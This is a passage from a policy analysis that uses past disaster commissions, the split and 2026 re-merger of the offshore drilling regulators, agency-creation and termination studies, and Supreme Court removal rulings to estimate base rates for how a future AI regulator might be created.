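The commission's co-chairman William Reilly called the split "a move to the good" but not enough, according to KUNC's *Oil Spill Commission* (2011). Reilly and the other co-chairman, Bob Graham, objected that the divided parts still reported to the same senior official (ENR's *Oil spill panel calls for new federal safety body*). The commission proposed a safety agency with more protection.

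| Feature | The commission's proposal | BSEE in 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A statute of its own | A secretarial order |
| Position | An independent agency within the Interior Department | A bureau under the same assistant secretary as the leasing bureau |
| Director | A technical expert whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms, for five or six years | A director with no fixed term |
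| Money | Fees from offshore companies | Mostly the annual budget that Congress approves |
| Scope | Offshore safety, including some work of the Coast Guard and pipeline regulators | The safety work of the MMS |

The proposed fees would have addressed a funding problem that the split did not. The industry was paying about $10 million a year in inspection fees, around 3 percent of the interim bureau's budget. The commission wanted fees to cover the regulators' costs, as they do at the Federal Communications Commission. It also wanted the safety agency to pay engineers on a scale like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's.

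After their commission closed, the commissioners formed Oil Spill Commission Action to press for their recommendations. In *Assessing Progress* (2012), they acknowledged "strong budgetary and operational rationales" for the department's design and praised the quality of the new bureaus' leaders, but they still urged Congress to write the separation into law.

Even the agency the commission proposed might not have counted as an independent regulator in the forecast. A fixed term alone does not stop a president from dismissing a director, so Congress would also have had to limit the grounds for dismissal. The department used the word even more loosely when it announced BSEE as an "independent agency" but placed it under the official who oversaw leasing.

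### What Congress and the industry did

The House tried to put the division into law with the *Consolidated Land, Energy, and Aquatic Resources Act of 2010* (CLEAR Act). The bill predated the spill, and its official title still described an older plan to merge federal leasing programs into one office. The House passed it 209 to 193 on July 30, 2010. The Senate never voted on it, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *2010 Scorecard Vote* (2010).

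According to a House section-by-section summary of the CLEAR Act, the bill would have:

- abolished the MMS and created three bodies by statute, with Senate-confirmed directors
- extended the safety bureau's work to drilling on federal land
- raised the maximum civil fine from $20,000 a day to $75,000 or $150,000, depending on the violation
- required monthly inspections of drilling rigs
- barred some Interior Department employees from working for certain companies for two years after leaving

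Congress did act on the money for repairing the Gulf. In June 2012, more than two years after the explosion, it passed the RESTORE Act as part of a transportation law. The act sends 80 percent of the Clean Water Act penalties from the spill to a Gulf Coast trust fund and created a council of federal and state officials to oversee part of the spending. The former commissioners had wanted the money spent only on restoring the environment, but the act also lets states spend it on economic projects. The council has no power over drilling, so creating it did not change which body regulates drilling.

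In 2011 the industry created the Center for Offshore Safety within the American Petroleum Institute, its main lobbying organization. The commission had recommended an organization separate from the Petroleum Institute and similar to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), in which companies would audit one another and report the results to their boards and insurers. In 2012 the former commissioners described the Center's start as slow and said it needed full independence to be credible.

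### The 2026 merger

Officials in the first Trump administration had considered reuniting the two bureaus, and Ocean Conservancy campaigned against the idea in *No to This Merger* (2017). The bureaus stayed separate through that administration and the next. On April 3, 2026, the Department of the Interior (2026) announced that it would combine them as the Marine Minerals Administration. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum made the merger official on July 10 with Secretary's Order 3451.

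Burgum gave his reasons in the order, the Department of the Interior's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*. The bureaus had duplicate leaders, computer systems and support staff, although they already shared office locations in Louisiana, California, Alaska and the Washington area. A single body could move experts where they were needed and would serve the administration's plans to produce more offshore energy and minerals. Burgum also argued that the safety reforms made since 2010 were now in regulations, which the merger would not change.

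The order only partly restored the MMS. Burgum kept the revenue office separate, under a different assistant secretary, to avoid conflicts of interest over money. But the old conflict also came from leasing, because whoever leases the seabed is under pressure to get companies drilling quickly, and leasing and safety now have the same director.

Burgum played down this second conflict, writing that reviews of the disaster had mainly blamed companies' operational failures, "not organizational deficiencies within the former MMS". The commission did trace the immediate causes to BP, Halliburton and the rig's owner, Transocean, but it also concluded that the agency's mixed duties had weakened it and left it more open to outside pressure.

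*'Exceedingly reckless': Deepwater Horizon vets slam Trump offshore overhaul* (Stevenson, 2026) reported that former investigators of offshore oversight objected within days of the April announcement. On July 8, two days before Burgum signed the order, four Democrats in Congress asked GAO to investigate whether the merger was "collapsing the firewall" between leasing and safety. They also questioned why the department was cutting staff while giving the new body more work on seabed minerals.

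The administration had proposed cutting the two bureaus' staff by a combined 20 percent. A House spending bill for 2027 would cut BOEM's budget by 20 percent and BSEE's by 11 percent, according to *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (2026), which Rep. Jared Huffman's office republished. At a hearing in May, Burgum responded to criticism of the cuts by saying he wanted "more inspectors" and would save on communications, computing and personnel staff. The order required the new director to expand the inspection program. The department could cut staff and still expand inspections if it saves enough on support staff, but a promise of more inspectors is weak evidence of expansion until the department hires them.

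Experts disagreed about whether the merger would harm safety. Walter Cruickshank, who spent years as an offshore energy regulator, said the new agency could still focus on safety if the department designed it well. Burgum's order left the most important choices open. The new director had nine months to settle the structure, including who would have authority over safety enforcement, and a year to report on changes to inspections.

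An early proposal from the new body gave critics more reason to worry. The Department of the Interior's *Transition to the Marine Minerals Administration* had promised "No Regulatory Rollbacks". On August 3, just over three weeks after the order, the new body proposed changes to the rules for exploratory drilling in the Arctic. The department said the changes would modernize the rules and keep strong safety oversight (Oil & Gas Online's *Department Of The Interior Proposes Targeted Updates To Arctic Exploratory Drilling Rule*). Anchondo (2026), in *Interior moves to ease Obama-era Arctic drilling requirements*, described the proposal as the Trump administration's second attempt to roll back safety requirements there. The proposal has no effect until the department finalizes it, and the administration could have made it without a merger.

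Later that month, the new body's acting director, Matt Giacona, was preparing to leave for Halliburton, as Patteson reported in *Trump’s head of offshore leasing leaving for Halliburton* (2026). Halliburton had supplied the cement for BP's well. The move does not show that Giacona did anything improper, but the employment ban in the 2010 House bill was meant to address such moves.

### How long the separation lasted

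BOEM and BSEE were legally separate from October 1, 2011, to July 10, 2026, about 14 years and nine months. Counting from Salazar's order in May 2010 would give just over 16 years, but one bureau still handled both leasing and safety for the first 16 months. In practice, some separation continued after July 2026, because Burgum let the old bureaus' staff keep their authority until the new director told them otherwise.

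The separation therefore easily passed the three-year test for lasting change. It also lasted through several changes of president, although each new interior secretary could have ended it. If the Senate had passed the House bill, Burgum would have needed Congress to repeal or amend it before merging the bureaus.

### Coding the case

| Question | Deepwater Horizon |
|---|---|
| Who held authority before? | The MMS |
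| Who held it afterward? | BSEE |
| What instrument made the change? | A secretarial order |
| How long did it take? | Just over 17 months, counting to October 1, 2011 |
| Does it survive in late 2026? | No, although the revenue office is still separate |

The main outcome is a reorganized executive agency, because the Interior Department split the MMS into new bureaus whose heads answered to the interior secretary. A secondary outcome is an industry safety body, the Center for Offshore Safety. Someone could instead argue that the disaster empowered an existing agency, since BSEE inherited the MMS's staff and legal powers, and the most important new safety rules came before BSEE opened. The split takes priority here because it changed which body could issue binding orders to drilling companies.

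The interim bureau held authority over offshore safety 90 days after the explosion and still held it after one year, although by then it no longer collected revenue. BSEE held that authority after three years. A forecaster who went by the agency's name at 90 days would have counted a new regulator, but the department had so far only renamed the old one and replaced its director.

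## How many commission recommendations were enacted

Congress never created the offshore safety agency that the oil spill commission wanted, and President Carter rejected his own commission's plan to put one administrator in charge of nuclear safety. But Congress created the Director of National Intelligence less than five months after the 9/11 Commission proposed the post. If a commission investigating an AI disaster recommended a particular regulator, this record suggests that the likely result would be a weaker version of the proposal, or whatever part of it officials could carry out without Congress.

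Commissions can only advise. Congress has created more than 170 of them since 1989, some just to plan commemorations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commissions* (2026). Critics complain that decision-makers mostly ignore the commissions' recommendations.

### Tama's study of 51 commissions

The political scientist Jordan Tama tested that complaint on all 51 national security commissions that reported between 1981 and 2006. *U.S. National Security Commissions, 1981-2009* (Tama 2013) extends his data to January 2009. Tama separates crisis commissions, which Congress or the executive branch sets up after a disaster or scandal, from agenda commissions, which they set up to advance a policy when there is no crisis.

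Tama measured influence in two ways. He checked whether the government adopted each commission's main proposals, wholly or partly, within two years, and he asked commission participants and government officials to rate each commission's impact from 1 to 5. The median score was 2.95, and the 9/11 Commission scored highest, at 4.61, according to *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16* (Holsti, Dahl and colleagues, 2012), a set of reviews of Tama's book with his reply.

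The Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *Recipe for Success* (2025) draws two averages from Tama's work. Executive-branch commissions created in response to a crisis saw about half of their recommendations implemented, while commissions without a crisis saw around 31 percent fully adopted. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the first counts recommendations "implemented" and the second those "fully adopted", and only the first is limited to executive-branch commissions. Neither average gives the probability that a commission's most controversial proposal will pass.

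The direction of the difference is more certain than its size. Tama (2011), in *Implications and the Effort to End the Iraq War*, reports that statistical tests supported his three predictions that commissions would have more influence if they followed a crisis, if the executive branch created them, or if they had a narrow task.

Tama thinks commissions influence policy more through political credibility than through expertise. When respected people from both parties agree on a proposal, politicians can assume that it is sound and safe to support, so the debate over reform tends to center on it. Credibility achieves little in ordinary times, because the agencies and interest groups that benefit from existing arrangements can usually block change, but a crisis makes those arrangements unpopular. Presidents often appoint crisis commissions to relieve political pressure, yet these commissions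 change policy more often than those whose creators wanted reform.

The other two factors affect whether a commission can agree on a report before the public loses interest. A president can appoint members faster than Congress can, and a president's appointees tend to be less divided. A commission with a narrow task also has fewer people to satisfy, but Just Security warns that one that looks only at a single agency's mistakes may miss the root causes of the disaster.

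These are tendencies, and the 9/11 Commission is an exception, since Congress created it and gave it a broad task. Its members made up for this by agreeing on a unanimous report and lobbying hard for it. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which reported on cybersecurity in March 2020, also had a broad task, and no crisis prompted it. Its staff turned 54 of its 82 recommendations into draft bills, and four of its members sat in Congress. Nine months after the report, the annual defense law included 22 of its provisions. A forecaster should therefore check whether a commission has drafted legislation and whether its members can get that legislation into a bill that Congress is sure to pass.

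The one-half figure may be too high for a commission on a domestic industry. Tama studied only national security, and in *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels* (The Wilson Quarterly, 2011) he argued that security institutions are easier to reform because the changes seldom affect most Americans directly. He wrote that the spending cuts and tax increases a fiscal commission proposed in 2010, by contrast, were bound to meet passionate opposition.

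### Scoring the four disasters

| Commission | Who created it | Time from disaster to report | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kemeny Commission | The president | 7 months | 44 recommendations, with the most drastic one rejected |
| 9/11 Commission | Congress | 34 months | 41 recommendations, with 13 graded B or better in 2005 |
| Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission | Congress | 28 months | None, because it proposed no reforms |
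| Oil spill commission | The president | Almost 9 months | B for the administration and D for Congress in 2012 |

The timing fits Tama's explanation. Both presidential commissions reported within nine months, and both congressional ones took more than two years. No commission had reported by the 90-day forecast date, so a forecast for that date has to rely on proposals already circulating before the disaster.

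**Three Mile Island.** A table from December 1979 compares how the president and the NRC responded to the Kemeny Commission's recommendations. It was compiled less than two months after the commission's report, so it is better evidence of what officials accepted than of what they later did. FEMA's new role, the industry's safety body and Carter's advisory committee came quickly because they needed no new statute.

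**September 11.** After their commission closed, the 9/11 commissioners formed a private group to press for their 41 recommendations. In December 2005 they gave the government one A-minus, 12 B's, nine C's, 12 D's and five F's, and marked two items incomplete. The Director of National Intelligence and the National Counterterrorism Center each earned a B. Two of the F's were for failing to distribute security grants according to risk and for keeping the total intelligence budget secret.

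The grades measured how well the government was doing, which is a stricter test than enactment. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board got a D even though Congress had created it a year earlier. Tama would count such a proposal as adopted. He argues that it would be unfair to hold commissions responsible for implementation, because they usually disband before agencies carry out their ideas.

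Democrats promised to enact the remaining recommendations if they won Congress in 2006, and they won. The Implementing Recommendations of the 9/11 Commission Act, which President Bush signed on August 3, 2007, tied more of the grant money to risk, required the government to disclose the total intelligence budget, and moved the privacy board out of the White House. The act came three years after the commission's report, which puts it outside Tama's two-year limit. A change of party control can evidently reopen a policy window that seemed closed.

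The Council on Foreign Relations credits the government with adopting 41 of the commission's major recommendations "either fully or in part". The commission made 41 recommendations in total, so this count includes some that Congress carried out only partly or not at all. The commission had called congressional oversight of intelligence dysfunctional, and wanted either one joint committee for both chambers or a single committee in each chamber with power over both policy and spending. Congress did neither. It did give one committee in each chamber the main responsibility for homeland security, but other committees kept jurisdiction over large parts of it. In 2004 the commission reported that the leaders of the Department of Homeland Security answered to 88 committees and subcommittees. Ten years later, the commission's former members put the number at 92.

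**The financial crisis.** Congress created the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission in May 2009 to explain the causes of the crisis, and set a deadline of December 15, 2010. That month a writer for the Hoover Institution described the commission as "essentially disintegrating", because most of its members had refused to meet the deadline. The report came out on January 27, 2011, six months after President Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act. The six Democratic appointees endorsed the report, and the four Republican appointees dissented.

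The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission recommended no reforms, so scoring it at zero would be a mistake. The case is still useful to a forecaster because Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau without waiting for the commission to finish, drawing on a professor's essay and a Treasury plan.

The former Deepwater Horizon oil spill commissioners also graded the response to their report, with separate grades for the three groups that had to act.

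| Year | Administration | Industry | Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | B | C+ | D |
| 2013 | B | B- | D+ |

Congress passed the RESTORE Act between the two report cards but still did not write the new offshore bureaus into law. The administration's better grades came from work it could do under its existing powers.

### What the counts leave out

The share of recommendations counted as enacted can depend as much on the date of the count as on the commission's success. Less than a year after the Cyberspace Solarium Commission reported, the government had implemented 22 percent of the commission's recommendations. Within two years the share was 58 percent, including partial implementation. After five years it was three-quarters, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies. An earlier study by Thomas Wolanin used a much looser test, which was whether a commission had at least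 one important recommendation acted on. Roughly half of 99 commissions met it, but a commission could do so even if dozens of its other recommendations failed.

Most counts also treat every recommendation as equal, so creating a new intelligence director counts the same as improving emergency radios. Tama's interview scores partly avoid this problem, but Loch Johnson, who reviewed Tama's book, pointed out that some rested on as few as two interviews. Johnson also noted that a commission on terrorism scored 3.08 although the government adopted none of its main proposals over the next year and a half. The Aspin-Brown Commission on intelligence scored only 2.78, and Johnson thought it had done more, though he was hardly neutral because he had worked for it.

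The people who assess how many recommendations were enacted often have an interest in the result. The 9/11 and oil spill commissioners were still campaigning for their proposals when they issued grades, and lower grades attract more press coverage. Assessors can also have an incentive to report success. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies houses the project that continues the Cyberspace Solarium Commission's work, and it presents that commission as a model for others.

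Some recommendations call for changes that were going to happen anyway. Interior Secretary Salazar had ordered the separation of offshore leasing from safety months before the oil spill commission endorsed it. The idea of a national intelligence director goes back at least to a 1971 report, and Lee Hamilton, the 9/11 Commission's vice chairman, had supported it before the commission began work. In his reply to the reviewers, Tama agreed that most commission proposals are old, but he argued that a unanimous endorsement from both parties can still win support for an old idea that lacked it.

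Whether a commission or an earlier advocate first proposed a plan matters less for forecasting which body will gain power than for assigning credit. A commission's endorsement of a plan that already has sponsors is still a reason to think the plan is more likely to be enacted.

### Who has to act, and who would lose power

| Who has to act | Carried out | Not carried out |
|---|---|---|
| The president or an agency | The FBI's national security branch | Better checks of airline passengers, which still got an F in 2005 |
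| Congress, by statute | The Director of National Intelligence, with less power than proposed | The offshore safety agency |
| Congress, by changing its own committees | A main homeland security committee in each chamber | One intelligence committee in each chamber with control of spending |

The examples suggest that proposals to change Congress itself do worst. A committee chairman who gives up jurisdiction over a subject loses influence over it, and no president can order the change. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission met the same resistance. It asked each chamber to create a cybersecurity committee, and five years later neither had done so.

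An agency may not act on a recommendation even when it has the power to do so alone. The FBI's national security branch came from the 2005 commission on Iraq's weapons, which made 74 proposals and received unusually close follow-up. President Bush told agency heads to report their plans for each proposal to Frances Fragos Townsend, his homeland security adviser, who met with them often and pressed them on the ones they resisted.

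Proposals about who holds authority fared worse than technical ones after Three Mile Island and Deepwater Horizon, but not on the 9/11 report card. Such proposals create obvious losers, and Glenn Hastedt, another of the reviewers, suspected that changes to organizations are harder to carry out than changes to budgets or staff. Regulators tightened training and equipment rules after both accidents, while the commissions' boldest plans for new agencies failed. On the 9/11 report card, however, the two new intelligence bodies got B's, and several practical tasks, such as finding radio frequencies for emergency workers, got F's.

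Those B's may be less impressive than they look. Johnson thought Congress had stripped the Director of meaningful authority over budgets and personnel, though Tama replied that the Director had still helped agencies share information. The three cases suggest that proposals about authority tend to survive in a reduced form, whereas a technical rule can pass more or less as written. Three cases are too few to settle whether proposals about authority fail more often than technical rules.

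When a recommendation is enacted in reduced form, the result often suits the president. Tama's *Crises, Commissions, and Reform* argues that reforms inspired by commissions tend to centralize policy-making and can help presidents assert power over agencies. The stronger NRC chairman and the Director of National Intelligence fit that pattern. The proposed offshore safety agency would have been harder for an administration to control.

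Three of the four disaster commissions proposed a new body or a new head for an existing one, and none had its main proposal enacted as written. Based on these cases, if a commission recommended an independent AI regulator, the full proposal would be unlikely to be enacted, and new powers for a body the president already controls would be much more likely.

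## Executive orders and statutes as ways to create a body

Presidents and cabinet secretaries can carry out some commission proposals within weeks, while Congress may take years or never act. But a body created by order is easier to abolish, as the 2026 merger of the offshore drilling bureaus showed. It also has only the power over companies that Congress has already granted. The table compares the four legal instruments that created or changed bodies after the disasters.

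| | Statute | Executive order | Secretarial order | Reorganization plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must agree | Both chambers and the president, usually with 60 votes in the Senate | The president | The secretary | The president, unless Congress objected |
| Speed after a disaster | 69 days for the TSA, 22 months for the Dodd-Frank Act | 27 days for the Office of Homeland Security | 29 days to order the offshore split, 17 months to complete it | 12 months to propose the stronger NRC chairman, 18 months to take effect |
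| New power over companies | Yes | No | No | No |
| Money | Whatever Congress provides, including fees | Existing funds until Congress approves more | The department's budget | Existing budgets |
| Who can undo it | Congress | Any later president | Any later secretary | Congress |

### What an order can do by itself

An executive order directs the president's subordinates. A president can use one to open an office, choose its head and tell departments to cooperate with it. The Heritage Foundation's *The President's Reorganization Authority* says that a president can also reorganize or abolish an office he established, but cannot fundamentally reorganize the executive branch in violation of an act of Congress.

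An order can bind a company only if a statute or the Constitution authorizes it. In 1952 the Supreme Court struck down President Truman's executive order seizing the country's steel mills because neither authorized it. The statute can be much older than the body that uses it. A secretary created the offshore safety bureau, but it could fine drilling companies from its first day because Congress had long before given the secretary authority over offshore safety.

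No existing statute clearly covers the training or release of frontier AI models. A president could claim that a broad older law does, but courts would probably require more than a plausible reading of it. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims an extraordinary regulatory power must show that Congress clearly authorized it. Justice Neil Gorsuch, concurring in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), listed the doctrine among the Supreme Court's tools for limiting what presidents can do through agencies.

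The Fair Employment Practices Commission, for example, had no such statute. President Roosevelt created it by executive order in 1941, when Congress would not pass any civil rights law. Howell and Lewis (2002), in *Agencies by Presidential Design*, explain that the commission could investigate complaints of discrimination in the defense industries but could not prosecute anyone. A bill to let it order employers to stop discriminating never left committee. Howell and Lewis still think the order mattered, because without it there would have been no agency, and later presidents built on it.

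Congress can close a body created by executive order by refusing to fund it. It seldom does, partly because a spending bill usually needs only a simple majority and partly because the body may already be operating. In 1960, Republicans in Congress rejected a proposal to study sending volunteers to poor countries, calling it a "juvenile experiment". President Kennedy then created the Peace Corps by executive order. By the time Congress moved to establish it by statute, the Peace Corps had 362 employees in Washington and 600 volunteers in eight countries.

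A president can also move a body's work to another body. In 1986 members of Congress tried to defund the White House office that reviews new regulations. The dispute continued into the next administration, and President George H. W. Bush transferred the reviews to a council under the vice president. The House voted in 1992 to stop paying the council's staff, but the Senate restored the money after Bush threatened a veto.

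### How 425 agencies began

Howell and Lewis used the official government manual to study 425 agencies that the federal government created between 1946 and 1995. They left out purely advisory commissions and counted an agency as new only if it had both a new name and a new set of functions. Congress created 180 of them by statute, and the executive branch created the other 245, or 58 percent.

| Instrument | Agencies | Mean observed lifespan | Heads with fixed terms | Rule on party balance | Inside the president's office or a cabinet department |
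|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | 180 | 17.6 years | 31% | 12% | 56% |
| Executive order | 43 | 8.8 years | 0% | 0% | 67% |
| Secretarial order | 172 | 12.1 years | 0% | 0% | 84% |
| Reorganization plan | 30 | 18.6 years | 10% | 7% | 47% |

Orders from department secretaries created agencies including the Defense Intelligence Agency, and four times as many in total as executive orders did. A new office is therefore most likely to come from a secretary's order, which someone watching only for a White House signing could miss.

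The lifespans understate how long the agencies lasted, because many were still operating when the records stopped in 1997. Howell and Lewis warn that the figures are useful only for comparing agencies with one another. Even that comparison is imperfect for reorganization plans, because presidents lost the power to submit them in 1984. Any agency created by a plan and still operating in 1997 was therefore at least 13 years old, while agencies created by other means in the early 1990s could not have reached that age.

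The differences in presidential control are clearer. No agency created by executive or secretarial order had a head with a fixed term, and none had to include members of both parties. Boards or commissions led 42 percent of the agencies created by executive order and 45 percent of those created by statute, but a board by itself did little to limit the president's control, because he could replace the members at agencies created by executive order whenever he liked.

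Among agencies with their own line in the federal budget, the first funding request, in 1992 dollars, averaged $4.1 billion for those created by statute and $174 million for those created by executive order.

Presidents relied more on orders to create agencies when members of Congress disagreed more with one another. Howell and Lewis measured how far apart members' views were within each chamber and between the two. When disagreement rose from well below average to well above it, a new agency became 10 or 18 percent more likely to come from executive action, depending on the measure. New agencies were also more likely to come from executive action during wars. They were less likely to come from orders when the president's opponents controlled Congress, perhaps because presidents expected Congress to refuse to fund them. A second test, which counted agencies per year, found no clear effect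 of opposition control.

These figures don't measure how likely a disaster is to lead to a new regulator created by order. Most of the 425 agencies had nothing to do with disasters, and the study omits every case in which the government considered creating an agency but didn't.

### How agencies end

*The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) follows every government agency created from 1946 onward and reports that 62 percent had ended by the close of 1997. Its count of 251 terminations among 426 agencies gives 59 percent, but either figure contradicts political scientists' long-held belief that agencies almost never end. An earlier study had found only 27 terminations among 421 agencies, but it left out agencies that began after 1923 and ended before 1973, an omission Lewis corrected.

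Lewis counted an agency as terminated if the government abolished it along with all its functions, or if it lost its name, its place in the government and some of its functions, even if its staff carried on elsewhere. A new name alone did not count, and neither did moving an agency whole into a larger one. For example, Lewis counted the Interstate Commerce Commission as terminated when Congress abolished it in 1995, although federal regulation continued under a new board in the Transportation Department that took over the commission's remaining work.

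The definition fits some of the disaster cases better than others. FEMA's move into the Department of Homeland Security would not count, because FEMA moved intact. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau would not count either, because it still exists, though much of its work has been stopped. A forecaster who wants to know whether a regulator is still doing its job therefore has to check more than whether it legally exists.

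Political turnover was one of the main causes of termination. In any given year, an agency's risk of termination was about 67 percent higher if the president belonged to a different party from the president in office when the agency was created. The risk was about twice as high when one party controlled both Congress and the White House, since the agency then had fewer defenders. When control of both had passed from one party to the other, the risk more than tripled.

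Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action. Lewis allowed for differences such as whether an agency was meant to be temporary and whether it had its own budget line. But part of the gap may reflect popularity, because a president whose proposal has broad support in Congress has good reason to seek a statute.

If an AI incident happened in 2027, the three-year forecast date would fall in 2030, after a new president takes office in January 2029. A body that President Trump created by executive order would count only if it survived the change of president, which would be less likely if a Democrat won.

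### The end of reorganization plans

Reorganization plans were once a middle course between executive orders and statutes. Presidents submitted more than 100 of them between 1932 and 1984, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Reorganization Authority*. Such plans created FEMA and the Environmental Protection Agency, and also strengthened the NRC's chairman.

The arrangement depended on the legislative veto, which let one or both chambers of Congress block an executive decision without passing a law. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), an immigration case, the Supreme Court ruled the legislative veto unconstitutional because Congress could change people's legal rights only by passing a bill in both chambers and sending it to the president. Congress had written nearly 300 such vetoes into law over 50 years, including the one in the reorganization statute.

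Congress replaced that veto in November 1984. Under *Public Law 98-614* (1984), a plan took effect only if both chambers passed a joint resolution approving it and the president signed the resolution. The new procedure was still faster than ordinary legislation, but if Congress did not act, a plan now failed instead of taking effect. The authority expired at the end of that year, and no president has used the new procedure.

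Republicans tried to revive the president's reorganization authority in 2025 through the U.S. House of Representatives' *Reorganizing Government Act of 2025* (2025), sponsored by Representative James Comer and Senator Mike Lee. The bill's page on the tracker wtfvote.us, *Reorganizing Government Act of 2025*, lists a committee vote of 23 to 20 in March 2025 and placement on the House calendar in January 2026. The full House had not voted on it as of June 2026.

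Senator Lee argued in the House Oversight Committee's *Chairman Comer and Senator Lee Introduce Bill* that the president needed authority to "right-size the government". House Oversight Democrats called the bill an enormous expansion of presidential power because it would drop the old ban on using a reorganization plan to abolish enforcement functions or programs created by statute.

The bill would do little to help a president create an AI regulator. It bars any plan that increases total federal employment or spending, so a president could expand an AI office only by cutting something else. The authority it grants would also end on December 31, 2026. A president who wants to reorganize the government after an AI disaster will almost certainly have to use executive orders or persuade Congress to pass a law.

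### How the Court ended removal protection

Congress used to be able to create a regulator whose heads the president could not freely dismiss, which no president could do by executive order. The legal basis was *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). President Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey, a conservative member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), without giving any of the reasons the law required. Humphrey's estate won the case after his death. The Supreme Court had ruled in *Myers v. United States* (1926) that presidents could dismiss executive officials, but it held unanimously that the FTC was different because its work resembled that of a legislature or a court.

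In *Seila Law* (2020) and *Collins v. Yellen* (2021), the Supreme Court refused to extend the exception to agencies with a single director. Neither case fully overruled the 1935 precedent, as Ballotpedia notes, so commissions with several members kept their protection.

In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for a majority of six that the Constitution gives the whole executive power to the president, who must be able to dismiss anyone who uses it on his behalf. The majority found that the FTC plainly used that power, and it overruled whatever was left of *Humphrey's Executor*.

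Roberts did not decide whether Congress can protect the judges of specialist courts outside the ordinary judiciary, such as the Tax Court, from dismissal. The Congressional Research Service says the ruling also left unclear whether presidents can directly dismiss lower-ranking officials whom agency heads appoint. Roberts accepted that a body with no executive power need not answer to the president.

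In *Trump v. Cook*, the Court based the Federal Reserve's exception on history, reasoning that the Fed follows the tradition of the First and Second Banks of the United States, which influenced monetary policy without full presidential control. The vote was 5 to 4, and Lisa Cook, the governor Trump had tried to fire, keeps her post while her case continues in the lower courts, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). An AI regulator would have no comparable predecessor. Placing it inside the Fed would probably not help, since the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau was legally part of the Fed when its director lost protection from removal.

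### What kind of AI regulator Congress could still create

Congress could still pass a law that creates an AI commission with binding powers and lets the president dismiss its members only for cause. Courts would probably strike down the limit on dismissal and keep the rest of the law, as they have done with other agencies. The president would then control every power that Congress had meant to keep independent of him. To prevent this, Congress could write into the law that the commission loses its powers if courts strike down the limit.

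A supermajority rule would make it harder for one party to use a commission. If the president's party held three of five seats and decisions needed four votes, at least one member of the other party would have to agree. The Congressional Research Service also suggests requiring a quorum, meaning a minimum number of members present. The Senate could prevent a quorum by refusing to confirm nominees.

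These rules can stop a commission from acting but cannot make it act. Justice Sonia Sotomayor pointed out in her dissent that a president can defeat a party-balance rule by firing every member of the other party, as happened at the FTC. If decisions needed four votes, those firings would paralyze the commission. The statute would determine who benefited. If companies needed a license to release a frontier model, a paralyzed commission could not issue one. If they could release models until the commission objected, it could not stop them.

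A body without binding powers has a better chance of keeping its protection. Roberts cited an older ruling that distinguished suing companies from investigating and informing, which an agency may do to help Congress. A board that investigated AI accidents and published its findings might therefore be protected, but this is uncertain because Sotomayor listed the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical disasters, among the agencies that the new ruling could change. Such a board would not count as holding binding authority in the forecast. Congress might also let a specialist court hear companies' appeals against an AI regulator, if the courts eventually approve protection for its judges.

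The justices' arguments about the FTC apply to an AI regulator too. Roberts argued for presidential control on the grounds that voters know whom to blame when one elected person is responsible. He doubted that independent agencies are free of politics, and quoted a 2001 article in which Elena Kagan, now one of the dissenters, wrote that shielding an agency from the president tends to increase Congress's influence over it. Gorsuch gave the example of Humphrey himself, a former congressman with close ties to a lumber industry that the FTC had investigated, who seems to have owed his seat more to party loyalty than to expertise.

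Sotomayor argued that independence keeps regulators from punishing a president's enemies and rewarding allies. Companies also invest expecting officials to decide by law and expertise. Gorsuch agreed with the ruling but shared part of this concern. He wrote that a company out of favor with the White House might survive an investigation by one agency, but perhaps not also a new rule from a second and a prosecution from a third.

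That danger is greater in an industry with only a few leading companies, because a decision about one company's model can also decide which of its rivals gets ahead. But independence is less useful in an emergency, as the five equal NRC commissioners found during Three Mile Island. Congress could still write into law a compromise suggested by the 1980 plan for the NRC. The chairman alone would give emergency orders, while the full commission would decide on licenses by supermajority and publish its reasons. The president could still dismiss any member, but would have to do so openly and more than once to control a licensing decision.

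Congress could also leave the regulator less to decide by writing the safety tests and deadlines into the statute. This would reduce the president's influence, but the tests might be out of date within months, and Congress would need a new law to change them.

The *Slaughter* ruling may also make Congress less willing to create a powerful regulator. Gorsuch warned that Congress can give the president a power by a simple majority but may need two-thirds of both chambers to take it back, because presidents tend to veto bills that reduce their authority. Members who distrust the president could reasonably vote against an AI regulator they would have supported in 2008. An expiry date like those in the surveillance laws would ease that problem.

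## Calculating the base rates on a wider set of disasters

A forecaster can calculate a first set of base rates from the four main cases. Each disaster has one main outcome, so the raw rates add up to 100 percent.

| Main outcome | Disasters | Raw rate | Rate with one imaginary case added to each outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| New independent regulator | 2008 crisis | 25% | 22% |
| New or reorganized executive agency | 9/11, Deepwater Horizon | 50% | 33% |
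| Empowered existing agency | Three Mile Island | 25% | 22% |
| Industry safety body | None | 0% | 11% |
| No lasting change | None | 0% | 11% |

The last column corrects for the small number of cases. None of the four disasters left authority unchanged, but four cases are too few to conclude that this never happens. The correction, devised by Pierre-Simon Laplace, adds two imaginary cases, one in which the outcome occurs and one in which it does not. If an outcome occurred *s* times in *n* cases, its estimated probability is (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2). For a new independent regulator, which occurred once in the four cases, that is 2/6, or 33 percent.

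Laplace's rule suits questions with two possible answers. Applied separately to all five outcomes, it produces estimates that add up to 150 percent. The version for five outcomes adds one imaginary case to each, so the estimate is (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 5), or 2/9 for a new independent regulator. With only four real cases, the same evidence gives 33 percent if the question is worded to have two possible answers and 22 percent if it is worded to have five.

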